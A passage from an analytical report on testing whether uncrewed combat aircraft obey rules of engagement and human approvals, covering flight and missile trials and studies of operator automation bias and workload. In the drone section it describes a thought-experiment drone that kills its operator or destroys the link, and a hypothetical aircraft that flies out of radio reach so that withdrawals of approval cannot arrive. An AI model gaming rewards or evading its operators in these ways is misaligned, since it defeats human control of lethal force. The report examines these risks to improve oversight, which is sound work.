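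The proof covers only the rules that someone has managed to write as formal specifications. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) states that it was not then possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use. Software may take over more of that translation, but a person still has to confirm that the formal version means what the ministers meant. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this kind of check, validation ("Did we build the right system?"), from verification ("Did we build the system right?").

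Even software that has been proven correct can break a limit if its sensor data is wrong. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift the CCA's estimated position by five kilometres, the aircraft may fire from neutral airspace while the software correctly finds that the estimated position is inside the box. Engineers can partly allow for this by proving a weaker claim, for example that the aircraft stays out of neutral airspace as long as the position error is below two kilometres. Whether this is enough depends on whether the enemy can cause a larger error, which electronic warfare specialists would have to assess.

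When an aircraft breaks a rule, investigators need to know why as well as what happened. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds to avoid an accident. A CCA's radar track looks the same whether it crossed a border because it misjudged its position or because its training made the shortcut worthwhile, but the first problem requires better navigation and the second requires different software.

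Wrong rules are harder to detect because the software appears to work. If a planner enters the border one degree of latitude too far north, the line moves by about 111 kilometres, and the software keeps the aircraft behind the wrong line, as the engineers proved it would. The proof tool cannot catch this mistake because it takes the coordinates as given, but a second planner can catch it by plotting the stored coordinates on a map.

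## Simulated combat and flight trials

A mathematical proof takes a program's inputs as given. In a simulation or flight trial, the program has to work with sensors, radios, weapons and people, so a trial can expose mistakes that a proof would miss. For rules of engagement and operator instructions, the relevant facts about each trial are what the human decided, what the software decided, and whether the aircraft kept to its rules. A trial tests a rule only if the aircraft had a realistic chance to break it, and most public trials have offered few such chances.

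### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, held a contest of simulated dogfights between programs from eight teams. Heron Systems, a small company, won with a program trained by reinforcement learning. The program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who fought in a simulator with a virtual reality headset, five fights to none.

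Many of the program's hits came from head-on gun attacks. US Air Force training rules forbid human pilots from making these attacks, because two fighters flying at each other while aiming can easily collide. The pilot had trained for years under that ban, but nobody had given it to the program, and the scoring didn't include it either. Pope and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's runner-up program, describe the simulated gun as a narrow cone in front of the aircraft's nose. An opponent took damage for as long as it stayed inside the cone, 500 to 3,000 feet away, whichever way it was facing.

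People therefore decided the starting positions and the scoring, and the software decided everything else. Without disobeying any instruction, it gained an advantage by not following a rule that every human pilot knew but no engineer had written down. The same could happen with ROE, which also rely heavily on pilots' training. For example, an order to keep watch on a neutral country's patrol aircraft may not include a warning that pointing a fire-control radar at it would be provocative.

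The contest is much weaker evidence of whether software could follow ROE in a war. The simulator gave each program the exact position and speed of its opponent, and the opponent was always an enemy. The programs did not have to identify targets and had nobody to ask for permission.

### Learned pilots in the X-62A

DARPA then tested machine-learning programs as pilots of a real aircraft, the X-62A, which is an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one of them fought a practice dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off. All the weapons were simulated.

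A collision could now kill people, so the programs had to meet flight-safety rules like the ones human pilots follow in training. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the software during the dogfights.

The X-62A trials are good evidence that a pilot program trained by machine learning can fly aggressively without endangering the other aircraft. They are weaker evidence that it follows rules exactly, because a safety pilot may let a small breach pass. The rules were also easy to express as numbers, such as distances and heights, and the programs never had to decide whether the other aircraft was hostile.

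The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Being able to make changes quickly is a benefit of this kind of testing, but it means the flights were not 21 trials of the same program. The flights also differed somewhat from the simulations, according to DARPA's programme manager at the time, who had expected this. A rule that holds in a million simulated fights therefore still needs testing in the air, where each trial costs far more.

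### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone with orders to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using.

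Many news outlets wrongly reported this as the result of a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton said that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, "We've never run that experiment", though he thought the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done. As a thought experiment, it illustrates a known problem with enforcing rules through score penalties. A program learns to avoid the penalised act and finds another way to earn the same points.

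The scenario also depends on whether the drone may fire when it receives no message, a design choice that most retellings leave out. Destroying the communications tower helps the drone only if it may. If the drone needs new approval for every target, and ordinary code outside the learned program enforces this, then losing the link would stop it from earning points, so it would have a reason to protect the tower.

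A less dramatic version is more likely with CCAs. Suppose an approval stays valid until the pilot withdraws it, and engineers train the software in a simulator that models radio coverage. If pilots in the simulator often withdraw approvals, the software may learn to fly behind mountains once it has an approval, because a withdrawal can't reach it there and it completes more attacks. It would not attack its own side and might not break any written rule. Making approvals lapse when the link fails would remove the incentive.

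### How often simulated decision-makers break rules

Studies of learned pilots in simulated air combat usually report how often the program wins or survives. AlphaDogfight showed that a high score can depend on a missing rule, so win rates are a poor measure of whether a program follows rules. Bagci and colleagues' study of mission-planning programs is a useful exception because it reported how far one program exceeded its limit in a particular scenario.

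In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, choose military actions in 90 simulated crises. All three selected civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models accepted more civilian harm in the later turns of a crisis.

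These figures are a good reason not to let a general-purpose language model choose targets unchecked, but they are a poor estimate of what a CCA would do. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, were not built for this work, and were making a commander's decisions about a whole crisis. Separate code with a list of protected sites could also have blocked some of the strikes.

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often a violation would have helped the program. Suppose a program crosses a forbidden border in 20% of the missions where crossing would help it, and never otherwise. Its violation rate is 20% if crossing would help in every test mission, but 1% if it would help in only one mission in 20. Testers should therefore report violations per opportunity and describe the opportunities. The US Air Force does not appear to have published any violation rate for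 its Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

### The MQ-28 firing of December 2025

The live trials of armed aircraft involved far fewer runs but real missiles. On 8 December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, shot down a target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing (2025) gives the most detailed public account of how the aircraft and crews divided the work:

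1. The MQ-28, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft took off from separate places.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took charge of the MQ-28, with responsibility for safety and for overseeing the engagement.
3. The MQ-28 and the fighter flew in formation. The fighter identified and tracked the target, and the three aircraft shared the targeting data.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position for the attack.
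5. The E-7A gave the MQ-28 authorization to engage.
6. The MQ-28 fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile for use beyond visual range, and destroyed the target.

People thus controlled target identification and permission to release the weapon. The software handled the flying, including the final change of position. Boeing does not specify whether the operator or the software chose when to launch.

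Early reports left unclear how much of this the drone had done by itself. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* noted that photographs showed no infrared search sensor on the drone, and considered whether the radar aircraft or the fighter had passed it the target. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described the MQ-28 as a "loyal wingman" to the E-7A and did not mention the fighter's part. Someone who read only that account could easily conclude that the MQ-28 had found its own target.

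The identification and the permission came from different aircraft. This is normal in air combat, where controllers often direct fighters towards targets that someone else has identified, but it made the E-7A operator's approval only as reliable as the shared track. The trial could hardly test the danger of a wrong track, because the crews knew to expect a target drone.

In step 2, control of the aircraft passed from one operator to another in flight. American services also want to pass CCAs back and forth between them during operations. A force that does this needs a rule for approvals still open at the handover. The safest rule is that they lapse unless the new operator confirms them, since the new operator may not know why the old one gave them. The Woomera trial did not need such a rule because it had only one target and one missile.

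Boeing called the shot the first air-to-air engagement by an autonomous aircraft with an AIM-120. The claim depends on specifying the missile, because Turkey's uncrewed Kizilelma had already destroyed a target drone with a Turkish radar-guided missile.

### Two American firings at digital targets

The US Air Force prepared for its first CCA firing in stages. A YFQ-44A flew with an inert missile so that testers could measure how the aircraft handled. Testers then checked the data link between the aircraft and the weapon, and used a simulation to make sure that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. In July 2026 the YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert after an operator ordered it to engage a track.

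The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target", but would not give more details. The missile's own radar had nothing in the sky to find, so the missile was presumably following data about the simulated target. An Anduril executive called the test "an end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike against a simulated target".

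A digital target is enough to test the chain from an operator's order to a launch, but not to test identification, because the testers create the track and already know it is correct. The Australian trial was more demanding in this respect because a fighter had to find and follow a real object.

Digital targets would be well suited to testing rules. After the operator approves an attack, testers could make the target cross a neutral border, turn it into an airliner, or cut the link, and then see whether the aircraft holds its fire. They could repeat this hundreds of times with an inert missile and a launch command that has no effect. The public accounts of the July test describe only a permitted attack on a valid target, so they don't show what the aircraft would have done if the attack had become forbidden.

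In November 2026, the other American CCA, the YFQ-42A, launched an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the China Lake range in California, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). Most of the publicity concerned the weapons bay, which helps the aircraft stay hidden from radar. Rogoway quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights had checked whether the aircraft executed operators' commands precisely, but does not report who approved the launch or when. Neither does DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), and a spokesperson for the manufacturer declined to tell the publication what the company had learned. The Air Force promised in July that only a human decides on weapon release for CCAs in general, so a human presumably approved this launch too.

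The Air Force gave both manufacturers production contracts in June 2026, before either aircraft had fired a missile. The firings could therefore only show afterwards whether the decision to buy was sound. The Air Force still has time to use test results before it sends the aircraft to war, since it plans to field the first ones towards the end of the decade.

A YFQ-42A crashed during testing in the California desert in 2026, and the Air Force grounded the type for about a month, until May. A crash is obvious, but if an aircraft fired a second after its approval had expired, people might learn of it only by examining the recorded data.

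### "Autonomous" in press releases

Public statements about the three firings put different weight on the software and the human.

| Firing | How officials or the company described it | Human role in the public accounts | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28, December 2025 | "autonomous weapon engagement" (Boeing) | A fighter identified the target, and an operator aboard the E-7A oversaw the attack the E-7A authorized | Jet-powered target drone |
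| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | A weapon sequence run "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters" (US Air Force) | An operator ordered the aircraft to engage a track | Digital |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | A "complex weapons shot" (General Atomics, in DefenseScoop) | No details in DefenseScoop or Rogoway | Digital |

If Directive 3000.09 had applied to the Australian test, the MQ-28 would have counted as semi-autonomous, because people selected the target. Boeing's phrase is still defensible in the everyday sense, since nobody steered the aircraft into position. Boeing's release also calls the mission proof of "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". That claim is harder to defend, because a crewed fighter found and identified the target, which is a large part of air combat.

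Manufacturers have reason to stress what their software can do, and governments have reason to stress human control, so people can read about the same kind of event and come away with opposite impressions. Readers could clear up most of the confusion if they knew when the operator approved the attack, when the aircraft fired, what it checked in between, and how the operator could have cancelled the attack. Neither Boeing's release nor the Air Force's July release includes any of these facts.

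### Flying without firing

Other trials tested how CCAs follow instructions, with no weapon involved. A YFQ-42A flew for four hours in the February 2026 test of Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program. Gerald Mako's article for the Lieber Institute describes the ground operator as "on the loop", able to intervene in real time, and the software as carrying out separate tasks within the limits of the operator's intent. Stassis describes the F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A in October as an airborne "quarterback".

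These flights support the claim that one person can direct a CCA without steering it. But Mako doesn't report how often Sidekick interpreted a command differently than the operator intended. Four hours without an incident could mean that the software interpreted every command correctly, or that the commands were too simple to misinterpret.

In April 2026, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, an aircraft for testing autonomy software, switched between three companies' programs during a single three-hour flight. It used Applied Intuition's Acuity and Accelint's software before returning to Northrop Grumman's own program, Prism, and kept manoeuvring throughout. Such switches would let an air force replace a weak program without buying a new aircraft. According to Mako, the flight produced data on performance and on how well the programs fitted the aircraft.

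Human control is vulnerable when a CCA switches programs. Suppose a CCA has permission to attack one track, has already fired one of its two permitted missiles, and must leave its patrol box by 18:00. If it switches programs at 17:50, the new program needs this information and must interpret it the same way. The new program might number tracks differently, so that an approval for track 14 now refers to another aircraft. One program might also apply the 18:00 limit to a missile's launch and the other to its impact.

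The best protection is a separate monitor that holds the limits and approvals outside the programs that companies supply and stays in place during the switch. Testers should still try switching during an approved attack. Mako's account of the April flight mentions mission-relevant manoeuvres but no simulated attack.

### A test pilot overrules a turn

Major Greg Search was the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes the first time the autonomy software controlled one of these aircraft in live flight. In this simple task, the aircraft had to keep to a given height and speed inside an area on a map, and the software had to work out which way to turn to stay there.

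The aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn". Search took over and ordered it onto a heading the team had already planned, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision. People had set the area, height and speed, and the software had chosen only the direction of the turn. The article does not report that the aircraft left its area, so that limit may have held.

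This is direct evidence that intervention can work, which most of the missile tests do not provide. But the conditions were very favourable. The link was working, Search's job was to watch this aircraft and take over, an expert was on call, and everyone knew which heading was safe. Search writes that in combat, a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may have time to instruct a CCA only once every five minutes. At 900 kilometres an hour, the CCA would cover 75 kilometres between instructions.

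Search draws a different lesson from the incident, that operators should learn to judge unexpected behaviour on its merits. Air Force manuals treat such behaviour as a fault, but an AI pilot may do something unexpected because it has found a better solution. If operators reject every surprise, they will stop the software from improvising, an ability the service paid for. Search therefore proposes a common manual for all such aircraft to teach them this.

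That is sensible for routes and formations, where there are many good answers, but it would be a bad principle for limits set by the ROE. A pilot may accept a clever route that stays inside the patrol box, but not an equally clever one that crosses a neutral border, because ministers set the border for reasons unrelated to tactics. Search assumes that target selection and the use of weapons will stay outside the software's role, which removes the worst cases but not all of them. An opponent could still mistake a surprising turn towards a fighter for the start of an attack.

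The article's most useful proposal for testing is to classify tasks by how hard they are for the software. A human finds a patrol area with one corner missing almost as easy as a rectangle, but for software trained on rectangles it might be harder than an entirely different kind of mission inside a rectangle. Search calls for using simulators to map how reliable the software is at each task, and warns that even an enormous amount of training would not protect against a bug in the latest update.

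Testers should use the real border for the invented mission over the strait. Staying inside a square over the Mojave a hundred times does not show that a CCA can follow an irregular coastline with a neutral country on one side.

### Combat beyond visual range

AI programs now routinely fly practice dogfights within visual range, and the next step is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme is meant to produce software for several aircraft fighting together at long range. The agency wanted to try the software first in F-16s, with a human on the loop, and then transfer it to drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022).

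DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program was flying one of the F-16s intended for this work. Engineers had fitted the jet with a kit that lets software operate the flight controls and sensors, without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The flights so far have involved one aircraft at a time, and Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reports plans to expand to several over the next 12 to 24 months.

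ROE matter much more beyond visual range than in a practice dogfight, where the opponent's identity is known and the main rules prevent collisions. Beyond visual range, the software works with tracks that may be wrong, and it has to decide when to switch on its radar and how close to approach an aircraft that may not be hostile. The situation can also change during a missile's flight, which may last a minute or so.

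When several aircraft fight together and a pilot approves one missile at one target, the aircraft must agree on which of them will fire it. If jamming cuts communication between them, each may assume that another has fired, or more than one may fire. Limiting how many missiles each aircraft can fire does not prevent the duplicate shot. One solution is for the pilot's approval to name the aircraft as well as the target, but the shot is then lost if that aircraft cannot take it.

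The F-16 flights will also make intervention look easier than it will be with a CCA. The pilot in the cockpit needs no radio link, can feel what the aircraft is doing and only has to flip a switch. Those are good reasons to begin with a crewed aircraft, but they mean that a low accident rate will be partly due to the pilots. To estimate how the software would perform by itself, testers need to count every time a pilot took over and work out what would have happened otherwise.

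Brigadier General James Valpiani, then a programme manager at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it in the confusion of modern war.

### Emerald Flag

The largest trial of American CCAs so far began in December 2026, when two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise focused on networks and command and control. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing CCAs for service, expected the first live demonstration of a complete chain of CCA tasks, alongside several types of crewed fighter on an offensive mission (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

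Bartlett said that the CCA part would be small, and that pilots' trust in the aircraft would matter as much as technical questions, such as "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?" Release permission begins with that button, so it is worth testing with busy crews and a crowded network. A mission with many aircraft can also produce mistakes that single-aircraft trials cannot, such as two pilots giving one CCA conflicting orders.

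Trust is a less reliable measure of success, because pilots may trust an aircraft that behaved well in an exercise that never seriously tested its rules. The exercise would give better evidence if the organisers included some attacks that the CCAs should refuse.

Outsiders may never learn whether they did. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would provide "limited details" afterwards and would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes. It had published no results by early December.

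### Jamming, deception, airliners and rare failures

None of the public accounts of the three missile firings mentions jamming. The most informative test would be to approve an attack, cut the link for a few seconds in some runs and many minutes in others, and record what the aircraft does. Air forces may have done this in secret. Mako notes that jamming can disrupt the merging of sensor data and the software's decisions, which makes it harder to confirm how an autonomous aircraft will behave.

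Resistance to deception is harder to test, because testers can use only the tricks they have thought of. An enemy who has captured a CCA, or watched many fight, can look for weaknesses that its makers never considered. Air forces can reduce this problem by paying a separate team to try to fool the aircraft, without telling the manufacturer which methods the team will use. But passing such a test shows only that a CCA resisted that team's tricks, and an enemy may have more time and better information.

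Testers also keep civilian aircraft away, for good reasons. The American firings took place in secluded airspace, and Trevithick and Altman think that crewed aircraft must have escorted the CCAs across the country to Florida. Keeping civilian aircraft away leaves the danger of mistaking an airliner for an enemy almost untested. Engineers could study it safely by running the identification software on recordings of ordinary air traffic. A program with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would label about ten of 10,000 airliner tracks as hostile, and engineers could examine each one.

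The remaining difficulty is the small number of trials. By the same calculation as for learned software, the three clean firings of the MQ-28, YFQ-44A and YFQ-42A are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%, and even this estimate is generous because it treats three different aircraft as one system. After 1,000 clean trials, the figure would fall to about 0.3%. Even if wartime conditions resembled the tests, a fleet of 500 CCAs that each fired two missiles could still make three wrongful launches at that rate.

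## Experiments on the people who supervise

Until the software proposes a wrong attack, nobody can tell whether a pilot who approves every proposal is checking each one carefully or not checking at all. The public missile trials never created that situation, but researchers can create it by giving people false advice, then count how many accept it.

A person with release permission can trust the software too much or too little. Automation bias may lead a pilot to accept a false "hostile" label. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment, may lead the pilot to refuse a valid attack or to overrule software that has correctly recognised an airliner. Crews have made both mistakes in war, the first with the Patriot missile system in 2003 and the second aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988.

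### Civilians who identified aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. Most then received advice they believed came from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others that it was still being tested. The advice was wrong about half the time, at random.

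Participants who received advice changed their answer in 23% of cases. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and more knowledge corrects this. People who got all five practice questions right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

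About half the advice was correct, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Many participants also couldn't do the task. With no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice questions right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence of who relies on AI, but weak evidence of how often competent operators abandon a correct answer because of AI advice.

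### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, and counted only the easier pictures, in which all the identifying features were at least partly visible.

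| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of trials with any AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for judging a human check on a weapon. After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it, the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. A pilot should likewise be warier of software that has seldom encountered a certain type of aircraft.

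Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians, though they say they can't prove it. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given millions of people direct experience of AI errors. The cadets were also volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

The last row of the table is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets' figures cover 516 trials, and the cadets had only about 519 easier trials with AI advice of any kind. The count therefore seems to include people who rejected nothing, because they were right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept their answer. The same mixing of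 trials would make the 8.3% and 18.2% underestimate how often wrong advice made people give up a right answer.

### Long periods of monitoring

People in these experiments were prompted for a decision every few seconds. But a human on the loop has to notice that a decision is needed, perhaps after an hour in which nothing went wrong.

In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally missed a fault. Participants caught about four-fifths of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied, but about a third when it stayed constant. The difference disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only job. Major Greg Search successfully took over a CCA in those easier conditions, but a fighter pilot in combat has several other jobs.

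Kahn and colleagues cite a later review with a similar finding, that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Supervisors may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. Suppose one program mislabels 10% of targets and the pilot catches 80% of the errors, so that 2% of targets remain mislabeled. Another program mislabels 1%, but the pilot has come to trust it and catches only a third of the errors, so that about 0.7% remain mislabeled. The second arrangement is safer, but nearly all of the safety comes from the software, so an air force would be wrong to describe the pilot as the main safeguard.

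Boredom causes a related problem. In a four-hour simulation that Mary Cummings and colleagues reported in 2013, operators supervised several uncrewed vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They spent almost half the time distracted. Four of the five best operators were distracted for more than a third of the session, but they checked back often enough to help when needed. That strategy can work if a problem can wait a minute or two, but a pilot who has 45 seconds between approval and launch cannot rely on it.

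### How many aircraft one person can supervise

Researchers on robots have a simple formula for the number of vehicles one person can handle, which they call "fan-out":

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each aircraft can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 15 seconds of it, one operator can handle five aircraft. The operator attends to one, serves the other four in the next 60 seconds and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

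In combat the situation changes faster and each decision is harder. If neglect time falls to 20 seconds and interaction time rises to 40 seconds, the limit is 1.5 aircraft per person, so the same person can no longer supervise two of the same aircraft. An air force that measures this limit on a quiet test range will overestimate how many aircraft a pilot can supervise in a fight.

"Acceptably" also needs a definition. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure neglect time until the vehicle's performance drops below a chosen threshold. A CCA might hold formation for an hour without help, while the information behind an attack approval goes out of date in 30 seconds. Its neglect time would then be an hour for flying and 30 seconds for following the rules of engagement, so a single figure for "how many CCAs a pilot can control" means little.

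The formula also assumes that no aircraft ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the interaction time:

vehicles per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each aircraft in the first example waits 15 seconds for attention, the predicted number of aircraft falls from 5 to 3. An aircraft may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences, and could arm and fire weapons only when preset rules of engagement allowed it. Including waiting time cut the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that aircraft needed help. More automation reduced the drop, but the prediction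 still fell by 36% when operators had to step in only for exceptions.

A fighter pilot has less attention to give than these operators had. In the first example, each aircraft takes 15 seconds of every 75, or 20% of a person's time. A pilot who can spare 40% of their time from flying, navigating and staying alive can supervise two aircraft, rather than the five that full attention would allow. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance dropped sharply once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, so even a person with no other duties should probably supervise only three.

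Olsen and Goodrich also point out that an operator has to remember what each robot is doing and can do, and that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. Making a robot slower can improve its score because it then takes longer to run into trouble, but this would be a poor way to improve a fighter aircraft.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a simulation study in which robots surveyed an area, found the formula too pessimistic. The largest useful team was always at least as big as the formula predicted, and the order in which the human dealt with the robots made a large difference. The result is believable for surveying, where an extra robot adds some coverage even if it spends time waiting. It is less reassuring for a CCA that is waiting for permission while an enemy missile approaches. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability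 of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found older versions of the formula too optimistic. In three experiments, autonomy alone did not determine how many robots a person could manage, and a model that measured the robot's ability separately from the person's habits of attention predicted the results better.

The US Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs one pilot will control. Trevithick reports past proposals ranging from three to eight per crewed fighter. By the simple formula, a pilot who needs 40 seconds per decision could supervise eight only if each aircraft could go 280 seconds without attention and the pilot did nothing else. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who helps run the office that buys these aircraft, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". This is his judgment, and the service has published no workload measurements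 to go with it.

### Four approvals in 67 seconds

Averages don't show the worst moments, when several aircraft need a decision at once. Suppose four enemy fighters are approaching two CCAs and their crewed fighter. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, the two sides go from 80 to 40 kilometres apart in about 67 seconds. If the pilot needs 20 seconds to examine and approve each attack, as in the invented mission over the strait, four approvals take 80 seconds, so the pilot can't finish the fourth before the two sides are 40 kilometres apart.

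This budget leaves no time for anything else. If switching from one target to the next takes five seconds, three approvals take 70 seconds and only two fit. The aircraft also needs time after the approval, and in the invented mission it fired 45 seconds later. To fire before the range falls to 40 kilometres, it would need its approval within the first 22 seconds, which is enough time for only one approval.

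A pilot under this pressure can let some attackers through or approve attacks faster than they can check them. Approving too fast is more tempting, and the mission record would show four approvals either way. Pilots can save time in several ways, but each has a drawback.

| Method | Decision time for four targets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each target separately | 80 seconds | At least one attack |
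| Approve the formation as a group | About 20 seconds | A separate check of each aircraft |
| Use a display that halves the time per target | 40 seconds | Information that the software leaves out |
| Share the targets between two people | 40 seconds | Simplicity, and independence from a second link |
| Rely on prior limits alone | None | Any human decision about these particular aircraft |

Group approval keeps the CCA semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. It works well if the four fighters took off together and have stayed together, but it is risky if they are grouped only because their symbols are near each other. If each label is 95% certain and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 81%. Perkins measured a similar drawback in robot teams, where group commands let one person handle more robots but made it harder to see and direct each one. A sensible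 rule would let the pilot approve a group but make the approval lapse for any aircraft that leaves it.

Limits set before the fight take no time to apply during it. They are the best choice for incoming missiles, which carry no crew and are less easily confused with airliners than aircraft are. Relying on these limits alone against crewed fighters would make the CCA an autonomous weapon and break the Air Force's promise.

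The research that Kahn and colleagues review suggests that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage with the machine's output and check it independently. Cropsey favours better displays. The general wants the choice of target to be "a largely intuitive decision", as simple as using a phone. Removing clutter from the screen helps, but an intuitive display can discourage checking, since the easiest response to a red symbol marked "hostile" is to approve. A display should make it quick to see why the software chose the label and which evidence conflicts with it, even if the decision then takes a few seconds longer.

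Software can also show the pilot which aircraft to attend to first. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, argue that operators need this help because missing the urgent task can be catastrophic. The drawback is that the software then influences which attacks a human examines carefully.

Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, warn that the growing flow of data from CCAs can overload operators and make them complacent and less alert. They propose brain-computer interfaces to overcome the limits of a 14-inch tablet. Such a device might let operators give commands faster, but it would not shorten the time they need to question a command. Hayhurst and colleagues themselves say that meaningful control requires the capacity to scrutinise how the machine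 picks targets, which takes time.

### AI help for battle managers

The US Air Force has tested AI with trained operators in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants were mostly battle managers, who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets from a ground station or a radar aircraft. The E-7A crew that authorised the MQ-28's missile shot did similar work.

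| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, not all of them workable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans in about 19 minutes, 48% of them workable | Plans in under a minute, 97% of them workable for the best tool |
| MASH, a follow-up, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one operator's account |

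In DASH 2 the software had to choose the best available weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that accuracy was "on par with human performance". But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that some plans weren't completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. A tired operator is more likely to approve a plan with a subtle error than one with an obvious error.

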